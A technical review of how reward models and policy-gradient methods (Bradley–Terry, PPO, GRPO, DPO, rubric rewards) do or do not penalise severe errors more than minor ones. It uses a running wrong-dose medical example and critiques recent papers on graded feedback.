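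A Bradley–Terry reward model would learn the gaps in the last column, $\log(0.95/0.05)$ and $\log(0.7/0.3)$. PPO can use these gaps directly, so a sampled S would have an advantage about 2.1 lower than a sampled M, whatever the baseline.

This is the best case for binary feedback, and it needs many labels. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is not enough to recover a frequency. The objection holds for a pair in isolation, but a reward model shares its parameters across prompts and can pool labels from many similar pairs.

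The estimates are least reliable when raters nearly all agree. If 20 raters compare C with S, there is a 36% chance that all of them choose C, and the fitted gap then has no finite value. Distinguishing a 99% preference (a gap of 4.6) from a 99.9% preference (a gap of 6.9) would take thousands of labels.

The learned gaps can also be badly wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one trained on plain comparisons and one on labels that also recorded how strong each preference was. The first misranked 433 test pairs by an average of 3.83 points, and the second misranked 282 by an average of 0.50. The two training losses may put rewards on different scales, which could explain part of the difference. Still, PPO would treat a mistaken gap of 3.83 as a strong preference for the worse answer.

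### Agreement is not severity

Even perfectly estimated frequencies measure how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, which can have little to do with the consequences of the worse answer. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair of answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in the worse one with a pair in which the worse one gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign each pair the same gap between its two answers.

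A severe error can also get a smaller reward gap than a mild one. Suppose most raters don't know what a normal dose is, and only 60% of raters prefer "Take 5 mg" to "Take 50 mg". The fitted gap is then 0.41. A typo that 99% of raters mark down would get a gap of 4.6, more than eleven times as large.

#### A theorem about rankings

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer would most prefer from labels that only record which answer is better for each prompt. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first model gives better medical advice on one prompt, and the second spells better on the other. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their labels are identical, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the spelling. Any algorithm must therefore return the same model to both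 developers, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that labels contain no noise. If raters chose the worse answer more often when the difference mattered less, the two developers would get different label frequencies, and an algorithm could tell them apart. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering intensity from repeated comparisons. The spelling example is a better argument against recovering it this way.

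The proof also relies on a trade-off between two prompts, but the argument applies to M and S, which answer the same prompt, because a policy is a distribution over answers. Suppose one policy always answers M, and another answers C 90% of the time and S 10% of the time. If C is worth 1, M 0.5 and S −2, the second policy is better, with an average of 0.7. If S is worth −20 instead, the second policy's average falls to −1.1 and the first is better, even though the ranking of the three answers hasn't changed.

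If training could make the policy answer C every time, the ranking alone would be enough, so the theorem only matters if improving some answers makes others worse. As evidence of this trade-off, Whitfill and Slocum report that 27% of 100 validation examples ended a DPO run with a higher loss than they started with. This is suggestive at best, because the loss on held-out examples can also rise through overfitting, and a higher DPO loss does not necessarily mean a worse answer.

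The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A yes-or-no label can reveal severity if the rater answers a different question, such as whether getting M for certain is better than a gamble between C and S. Someone who values C at 1, M at 0.5 and S at −2 would prefer the gamble if the chance of S were below one in six. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as future work. So the main obstacle seems to be the question developers ask raters, more than the binary form of the reply.

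#### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Their own solution is to ask labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and it took them roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. One labeler would pay 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

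Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted to such amounts leads to the most preferred model, given enough data. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible answer and that an improvement worth $5 to a labeler is exactly five times as valuable as one worth $1. It also leaves out labeling errors. The real data are further from this ideal:

- No money changed hands, and some of the amounts are multiples of a reference improvement instead of money.
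- Each pair in the training data has a single labeler. A separate check found about 67% congruence between labelers.
- The amounts are divided by each labeler's standard deviation to put everyone on one scale. If one labeler happened to see more dangerous answers, this step would shrink those penalties.

Two of their checks on the data are weaker than they look. They treat the finding that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, and it implies nothing about how values spread across different pairs. They also found that a version of DPO trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO, but this is expected because only the first was trained to predict them.

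The examples still suggest that people can express large differences in importance, and in trials the new version of DPO helped mainly on pairs that labelers valued highly. Human ratings of severity also seem fairly consistent. In Wang's study, the average of three expert raters had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for a single rater. Neither approach helps if the rater doesn't know that 50 mg is dangerous.

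### Penalties that depend on the success rate

Some methods do penalise certain failures much more than others, even with a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a prompt's group of answers from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this does to binary rewards. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The table compares these with advantages that skip the division:

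| Success rate | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO | Correct, no division | Wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 40% | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| 99% | +0.10 | −9.95 | +0.01 | −0.99 |

In the dose example, with a success rate of 40%, M and S both get −0.82. Across prompts, the penalty varies with the policy's success rate, not with harm. A trivial slip on a prompt the policy usually gets right can get nine times the penalty of a dangerous answer to one it usually gets wrong.

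*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) follows this effect through training. As accuracy rises, most advantages approach zero, while a shrinking number of failures have large negative advantages, which can make the updates unstable. PPO with a learned baseline shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a value model that predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone. If its predictions are accurate, this gives the last two columns of the table. They describe the result as a stronger signal when the model is "confident but wrong", where confidence means the expected success rate on the prompt.

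The penalty can be made independent of the success rate $p$. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, test several weightings that favour hard prompts. One gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1 and every correct answer $(1-p)/p$. A 3-billion-parameter model that began with 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles reached about 80% with this weighting and 74% with GRPO. When models started at 30% or 40%, the choice of weighting made no notable difference. With this weighting, a slip on an easy prompt gets the same penalty as a dangerous answer to a hard one, instead of a larger penalty.

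### Confidence as a stand-in for severity

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, get varied rewards out of binary labels by using the model's own confidence. They train language models to make two-way decisions, such as whether a text is harmful, and set the reward for choosing answer $a$ to

$$r = \kappa\, s\, \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x),$$

where $s$ is positive for a correct choice and negative for a wrong one, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. The aim is to encourage decisions that are both confident and correct.

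As printed, the formula does the reverse, and maximising this reward would teach the model to choose the wrong answer. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, a correct choice gets a reward of zero or less and a wrong one gets zero or more. For example, with $\kappa = 1$ and $s = \pm 1$, a correct choice with probability 0.9 gets −0.11, and a wrong choice with probability 0.1 gets +2.30.

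The published algorithm reverses the sign a second time by adding the PPO objective, which developers normally maximise, to a total loss that it minimises. The PPO part of the update therefore favours correct choices. But the total also includes the log-probability of the correct labels without a minus sign, so minimising that term lowers their probability. The clipping also works backwards, because a correct choice keeps its gradient when its probability has risen above the clipping range and loses it when its probability has fallen below the range.

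The code probably uses different signs from the paper, since the trained models reached accuracies of up to 99.56%. But without a term that encourages varied choices, accuracy on film reviews fell to 7.74% for one model and 4.82% for the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models either chose the wrong label almost every time or often failed to produce a valid one. A sign error could make them choose the wrong label, but so could other training failures. The comparison with cross-entropy training isn't very informative, because that baseline scored only about 55% on the same reviews, an easy task for much older classifiers.

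Correcting the sign wouldn't make the reward reflect severity. The penalty for a wrong answer would be $\log\pi$, which is −1.20 for M and −2.30 for S in the dose example. S gets the larger penalty only because the policy gives it a lower probability. If that probability rose to 0.9, the penalty for S would shrink to −0.11, even though the policy would then be most likely to harm someone. A penalty that grew with confidence would avoid this, but it would be larger for M than for S in the original example.

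### Putting severity into the reward

A developer who knows the consequences of each error can include them in the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), for example, gives more weight to severe errors in image captions. For the dose example, suppose C earns 1, M 0.5, S −2 and O 0. The average reward at the start is $0.4 + 0.15 - 0.2 = 0.35$, and subtracting it gives the advantages. The last two columns compare one average step under these rewards with one under the binary reward, both with a learning rate of 1:

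| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Average push on logit | Probability before | After, graded | After, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | +0.65 | +0.260 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| M | 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.045 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.252 |
| S | −2 | −2.35 | −0.235 | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.091 |
| O | 0 | −0.35 | −0.070 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.175 |

The push against S is nearly six times as strong as under the binary reward. The share of wrong-dose answers that are dangerous falls from 25% to 20%, whereas the binary reward raised it to 27%.

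At first, training reinforces M even though it is a wrong answer. Each sampled M has a positive advantage, and M's logit rises on average. Its probability still falls, because C's logit rises by much more. M's advantage is positive because the harsh penalty on S lowers the average reward. If S earned 0, like O, the average would be 0.55 and M's advantage would be −0.05. In this example, the average reaches 0.57 after two steps, and M's advantage is then negative.

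#### When credit for a mediocre answer holds up training

The outcome is worse if the policy starts out much more likely to answer M than C. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. When each answer's logit is a free parameter, it rises as long as the answer's reward is above the current average, at a speed proportional to the answer's probability. The logit of a common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore rise faster than that of a rare answer with the best reward.

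Suppose the policy starts with C at 0.01, M at 0.60, S at 0.01 and O at 0.38. The table gives the average pushes under three sets of rewards, per unit of learning rate:

| Rewards for C, M, S, O | Push on C's logit | Push on M's logit | Change in C's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, −2, 0 | +0.007 | +0.126 | −0.026 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.010 | −0.006 | +0.015 |
| 1, 0, −2, 0 | +0.010 | +0.006 | +0.005 |

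Under the graded rewards, C becomes *less* likely even though it has the highest reward. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer starts out rare enough, training can stall around the mediocre one for an arbitrarily long time. Under-rewarding the mediocre answer then speeds up learning, so this error in the reward helps. A binary reward introduces the error automatically, but it also removes the extra penalty for S. The third row keeps that penalty and withholds credit only from M, which seems a reasonable compromise when C is rare.

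The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that don't share features, so Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two extra instructions. The partial-credit reward was 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the binary reward was 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the binary reward led it to learn both. When they were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where one instruction was much easier and the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the binary reward.

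#### Errors that the average hides

Under the same analysis, some reward errors count as benign because they hardly affect how fast the true average reward grows. An error is usually benign if the assigned reward is below the policy's starting average, or if the policy rarely gives the answer. By that standard, giving S a reward of 0 instead of −2 would be benign, since S loses probability either way. But S's logit would fall by 0.055 in the first step instead of 0.235, and users would see the dangerous dose more often while S's probability was falling.

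Rare severe answers are a bigger problem. If S has a probability of 0.001, an advantage of −2.35 produces an average push of only about −0.002, even though a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies could matter a great deal to users.

Standard tests of reward models also count every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose ignoring a mistake if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models, this usually predicted the results of training better than the standard measure did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The proposed measure is based on harm to training progress, so it also wouldn't distinguish a typo from advice that could cause an overdose.

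### What clipping and normalisation leave of the grading

PPO's clipping limits the effect of graded advantages. A more severe penalty gets S to the cut-off sooner but doesn't move the cut-off, which depends on the sign of the advantage and not its size. Samples of S stop contributing to the gradient at a probability of 0.08, whether the advantage is −0.4 or −2.35. One step with the graded reward takes S to 0.072, so its samples stop contributing, while one step with the binary reward leaves S at 0.091, where they still contribute. PPO then resets the cut-off for the next batch based on the new probability.

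Dividing by the standard deviation loses more information about severity. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of two answers, rewards of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. In the dose example, M gets −0.71 when C and M have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and S also gets −0.71 when C and S have rewards of 1 and −2. Normalisation also removes the difference between the gaps of 0.85 and 2.94 learned from repeated comparisons, so a developer could pay for thousands of extra labels and lose the information they add in the last step before the update.

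Larger groups preserve some of the grading, but not its scale. Consider a large group with the four answers in their starting proportions, and compare a reward of −2 for S with one of −20:

| Reward for S | Advantage of C | Advantage of M | Advantage of S | Advantage of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.75 | +0.17 | −2.71 | −0.40 |
| −20 | +0.40 | +0.31 | −2.99 | +0.23 |

Making the penalty ten times as harsh hardly changes the push against S, because an answer that makes up a tenth of the group can never get an advantage below −3. The larger penalty mostly affects the other answers. C loses almost half of its advantage, M's advantage becomes nearly as large as C's, and training reinforces giving no answer instead of discouraging it.

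One remedy is to skip the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO do. In groups of two, M would then get −0.25 and S −1.5. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned reward model scored them. Such scores are noisy and often close together, so dividing can amplify the noise. On maths problems with binary rewards, removing the division made little difference. In Liu and colleagues' test of calling software tools, however, a model trained without the division learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format.

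Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results. A developer could use one reward for correctness and another for safety. In a group of C and M, only the correctness reward differs, so M gets −0.71. In a group of C and S, both rewards differ, so S gets −1.41. The developer can penalise S more heavily by giving the safety reward a larger weight after normalisation. With a weight of 4, S gets −3.54 and M still gets −0.71. A final rescaling across the whole batch changes both numbers by the same factor, so the penalty for S remains five times the penalty for M.

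Reward weights don't always have the intended effect, though. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, models often optimize for the easier one regardless of the weights. They had more success when they gave the easier reward only to answers that also met the harder goal.

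## Experiments with graded labels and rewards

Researchers have graded both the labels on pairs of answers and the rewards for sampled answers. Most of these experiments graded overall quality, often with another language model as the judge, and reported average scores, so a better result doesn't necessarily mean fewer dangerous answers. As early as 2023, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* had raters mark the irrelevant, false or incomplete parts of an answer, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault before running PPO. This method locates faults but doesn't distinguish a false dose from a false date.

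### Target margins and weights

A grade can enter pairwise training as a target. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma(m - \gamma),$$

where the target margin $\gamma$ is larger for a stronger preference. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the developers of Llama 2 tried this on reward models, with targets of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers that raters called significantly, plainly, slightly or negligibly better. In DPO the coefficient changes from $\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\sigma(\gamma - m)$. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, that is $0.5\beta$ without a target, $0.73\beta$ with a target of 1 and $0.95\beta$ with a target of 3. It can never exceed $\beta$, so no grade can do more than double the first push.

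Multiplying the loss by a weight has no such ceiling. The developers of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human comparisons graded by strength, used weights of 3, 2 and 1. Another option is a soft label, which treats the grade as the share $p$ of raters who would prefer the better answer. The coefficient is then $\beta(p - \sigma(m))$, the same as for repeated comparisons. The table leaves out $\beta$ and compares a significantly better answer with a slightly better one:

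| Margin so far | Target of 3 | Target of 1 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 1 | Soft label 0.95 | Soft label 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

With target margins, the strong preference starts with a gradient 1.3 times as large as the weak one's. This ratio grows towards 7.4 as the model's margins widen, so the grade mainly determines how long a pair keeps training. If the loss is weighted by grade instead, the ratio stays at 3. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's step don't change that ratio, because they remove only a multiplier that all pairs share. Soft labels set a finite margin at which a pair's gradient is zero, and the gradient reverses if the margin goes past it.

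In the dose example, one ungraded DPO step on C and S lowered S from 0.100 to 0.094. A target margin of 3 lowered it to 0.088, and a weight of 3 lowered it to 0.082.

A target margin also has a simple reading as a cost. Written out as a softmax over the two rewards, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{\gamma}e^{r_l}},$$

so a target of 3 counts the rejected answer as if it were about 20 times as likely. The same device works for cross-entropy training. If S carries a cost of 10 and the other answers a cost of 1, the pushes on C, M, S and O change from (+0.6, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2) to (+0.79, −0.16, −0.53, −0.11). S now gets more than three times the push that M gets, instead of a third of it.

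Weighting the cross-entropy loss by severity doesn't teach the model which wrong dose to avoid, because the weight scales every push equally. If a developer gives five times the weight to medical examples, or to the tokens that state a dose, all four pushes grow fivefold and M still gets three times the push of S. The model will learn the correct dose sooner, which may be useful. A fair test of such weights needs a control that gives the same extra weight to dose tokens regardless of danger, because extra training on numbers and drug names may help anyway.

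### Comparing one preference with another

Raters who agree on which answer is better often disagree on a numerical score. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask raters which of two preferences is stronger. Each judgement is still a single bit, but the two preferences can come from different prompts. The comparison therefore provides the information about relative strength that was missing from Whitfill and Slocum's example of medical advice and spelling.

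The weaker preference's current margin $m_{\text{weak}}$ becomes the target for the stronger one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

Training treats $m_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Unbounded targets made training unstable, so Chittepu and colleagues keep them between zero and a fixed maximum and compute them from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

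Only the stronger preference in each comparison gets a gradient. If the comparisons are random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets one nine times as often as a preference stronger than 10% of them. The method therefore sets a target margin and also roughly weights preferences by their strength.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. In the main runs the strength of a preference was the difference between two scores that language models had assigned. In a second set of runs, on 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge:

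| Method | Main runs | 5,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Target margin equal to the score difference | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Loss weighted by the score difference | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Comparisons of random preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

Weights did much worse than target margins, even though they had a larger effect on the first update. But a fixed target, which doesn't depend on the grades, also gained almost 5 points in the main runs, so some of the benefit of target margins must come from pushing all pairs further apart. The average score difference in this dataset is probably above 1, so a fixed target equal to that average would have been a stricter control. Replacing the comparisons with random labels lowered the win rate, which shows that the comparisons carried some information.

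A variant that compared every preference with two weaker ones ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, against 71.2% for DPO. This average can be misleading, because the variant did better than DPO on weak preferences but worse on strong ones, which is undesirable if strong preferences include the dangerous errors. Random labels slightly raised the variant's accuracy, so the gain seems to come from how it samples pairs. Its win rate in the main runs was only 57.8%.

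The closest these experiments come to measuring harm is the safety section of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. Random comparisons raised the safety score from 71.5 to 81.9 when the strengths came from the dataset's scores, but lowered it from 64.1 to 62.5 when they came from GPT-4.1's judgements. These two results aren't enough to conclude that grading helps with safety.

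### Targets that depend on the model's own confidence

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the target margin for each pair from the model's own scores instead of an outside grade. The target is higher for pairs that the model already separates widely and lower for pairs that it scores almost equally. A penalty keeps the targets from drifting far apart. The method is meant to reduce learning from ambiguous pairs, whose labels are more likely to be wrong.

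The paper's example is a question about relieving stress. Hiking and stretching get similar rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, so that pair is ambiguous. Talking to friends gets 0.8 and drinking more alcohol gets 0.1, so that pair gets a higher target. The target is higher only because the model already rates the advice to drink poorly, not because the advice is harmful. If the model rated the two answers equally, the target would be lower, even though that is when a correction would be most needed.

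The method seems to improve ordinary quality. Added to SimPO, it beat the best competing method by a relative 4.4% on average across four models and three measures. When Sun and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, it raised Mistral's average score from 23.1 to 24.7. These are all average win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so they don't measure how the worst answers changed.

Results from Pang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a useful amount from close pairs, in which case lowering their targets or dropping them would not make sense. They switched from DPO to cross-entropy for the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5. Compared with DPO on all pairs, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% to 14.42%, but lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%.

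Higher thresholds gave worse results than DPO alone. The AlpacaEval figure was 6.48% at a rating difference of 1, which sends about a quarter of the pairs to cross-entropy, and 3.80% at 1.5. The result therefore supports using cross-entropy on the closest tenth of pairs and not many more. Another reason to keep these close pairs in the dataset is that the ratings came from language models. If a judge model misses an extra zero in a dose, it will give the two answers nearly equal ratings, and a filter that removes close pairs would discard one of the most important labels in the dataset.

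### Reward models that predict the strength of a preference

*Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the targets instead of setting them by hand. Human raters had graded each HelpSteer2 pair on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The reward model computes the gap $s$ between the two answers' rewards, and a set of learned thresholds divides the possible gaps into seven intervals, one per grade. For a grade whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$, differentiating the log-probability gives the push on the gap:

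$$\sigma(a - s) + \sigma(b - s) - 1.$$

This push is zero when $s$ is halfway between the thresholds. A slightly better answer therefore gets a modest lead in reward, and training reduces the lead if it grows too large. The top grade has no upper threshold, so $\sigma(b - s)$ is 1 and the push becomes $\sigma(a - s)$, the same as in the target-margin loss with $a$ as the target.

This model reduced the number of misranked pairs from 433 to 282 and their average gap from 3.827 to 0.501, compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model. Only the average gap depends on the scale of the rewards.

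The two models' rewards are very probably on different scales. With one label per pair, a Bradley–Terry model can keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly, which also widens the gaps on new pairs it ranks wrongly. The ordinal model has a penalty on the size of its thresholds, which also limits the size of its rewards. In a test on a related dataset, rewards grew without limit when the penalty was removed.

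The errors also fit this explanation. The plain model's largest errors were around 20 and the ordinal model's around 2.5, a factor of 8, and the averages differ by a factor of 7.6. These factors would be equal if one set of errors were a scaled copy of the other, so a difference in scale could account for most of the second figure. Dividing each model's errors by its own typical gap between answers would show whether it does.

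The plain model's overconfidence would still distort PPO's updates, but a developer could correct for this by dividing all the rewards by a constant or increasing the KL penalty, without collecting grades.

The ordinal model's predictions of the grades are better evidence that it learned from them. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for reward models trained with fixed targets, weights or soft labels were 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to those models' own rewards. The ordinal model's advantage in ranking accuracy was less consistent. The main ordinal method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset, and one of the simpler graded methods beat it in the other three.

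Exact grades may not matter much for ranking. Randomly moving every training label up or down one level gave a RewardBench average of 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The paper presents this as robustness to noise, but the result also suggests that a coarser scale would have worked about as well. None of these tests measures danger, because the raters graded how much better one answer was overall.

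### Sparse rewards and noisy ones

For sampled answers, the usual argument for graded rewards is that a policy may earn an all-or-nothing reward too rarely to learn from it. Suppose a medical answer has to meet 18 criteria, and the policy meets each one independently 80% of the time. Only 1.8% of its answers will meet all 18, and a group of six answers will contain none that do about 90% of the time. GRPO learns nothing from such a group because every answer has the same reward. Partial credit would make the rewards differ in nearly every group.

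Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether a source supports a claim, and to give its evidence and reasoning along with the verdict. With a pass/fail reward for the verdict alone, the model made no progress in 350 steps. With separate automatic scores for format, evidence, reasoning, verdict and error diagnosis, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.9 to 69.0.

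They blame sparse rewards, but their numbers don't fit that explanation well. The model initially earned the binary reward about 37% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight would contain both successes and failures 97% of the time, so nearly every group should have provided a training signal. By the end, the typical spread of rewards within a group had fallen to 0.05. A group of eight with even one success or one failure has a spread of at least 0.33, so most groups must have contained only successes or only failures by then. The policy may have lost its variety for some other reason.

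With the graded reward, readable output also rose from 72% to 100%. If the test counted unreadable answers as wrong, this could explain part of the improvement in F1, separately from any effect of grading correctness more finely. Some of the grades are odd. Good reasoning with the wrong verdict receives about 0.63, while the right verdict with poor reasoning receives about 0.28, although a user who acts on the verdict would prefer the second answer.

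A worse flaw is that the bonus for confidence rewards overconfidence, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as calibration. It adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts only 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong, so the policy does best by claiming complete confidence whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being right. The scheme also gives no extra penalty for a dangerous mistake, so it penalizes missing an inflated dose no more than missing an inflated attendance figure.

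*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared binary and graded rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B to translate maths problems from English. Both rewards judged a translation by whether the model could still solve the problem. The binary reward was 1 if at least one of six attempts succeeded. The graded reward was 1 if accuracy stayed within 20 percentage points of accuracy on the English original, 0.5 if it fell further, and 0 if every attempt failed. Average accuracy on a multilingual maths test was 47.4% with the binary reward and 46.8% with the graded one.

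Liu and colleagues suggest that noise explains the result, and a quick calculation supports them. If a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time in either language, then with six attempts at each version, the translation will score more than 20 points worse by chance about 19% of the time, which lowers its graded reward. Its binary reward will wrongly be zero only when all six attempts at the translation fail, which happens 1.6% of the time.

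A difference of 0.6 points on one small model, with no error bars, is weak evidence that binary rewards are better. In the same study, restricting translation training to problems the model could reliably solve in English raised accuracy by 1.7 points. That filter removes many cases in which a good translation gets a zero because the problem is too hard, so how accurately the reward reflected translation quality probably mattered more than the number of reward levels.

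The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to, because one binary reward is much easier to earn than the other. The easier one requires only one success in six attempts, so successes are common and extra reward levels mostly add measurement error. GRPO then magnifies any chance difference between two equally good translations because it divides by the spread of rewards, whereas a tie under the binary reward would have produced no update. The harder one requires meeting 18 criteria at once, so partial credit supplies information that the binary reward misses.

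A large penalty for dangerous answers should remain effective despite this kind of noise, provided the judge can recognise those answers. If C earns 1 and S earns −2, small errors in either score won't change which one training favours. Such errors can much more easily reverse the ranking of a good answer and a slightly better one.

### Rubrics and a clinician's verdict

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the dose example. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on questions about heart problems. Each question had a rubric that listed criteria worth positive or negative points, and a judge model decided whether the answer met each criterion. The rewards gave partial credit, and the best version added a bonus for longer rubrics.

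On 500 held-out questions, that version raised accuracy from 0.362 to 0.502. Two older ways of turning rubrics into rewards, both also graded, reached 0.396 and 0.412. The comparison therefore favours one form of partial credit over others but doesn't test graded rewards against pass/fail ones. The improvement over the original model also includes the effect of a round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly.

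Adding up points can also hide a severe error. In the paper's example rubric for chest pain, an answer gets 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning emergency services and 1 for listing warning signs, and loses 2 for giving unsafe medication instructions. An answer that does all of these scores 3. One that only advises emergency evaluation scores 2, although it may be much safer to follow. A large enough penalty would reverse the order. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses such severity weights for errors in image captions. Testing their effect would require comparing them with equal weights and counting severe errors separately, since the average score could rise whether or not severe errors became rarer.

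A practising clinician reviewed 56 answers from the trained heart model. The clinician rated 34 acceptable and only one unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. Only one answer contained an incorrect fact. The most common fault, found in nine answers, was failing to ask for relevant information. Five answers missed a needed emergency referral, and four gave false reassurance. The clinician didn't review answers from the model before training, so it is unknown whether the graded reward made dangerous advice less common.
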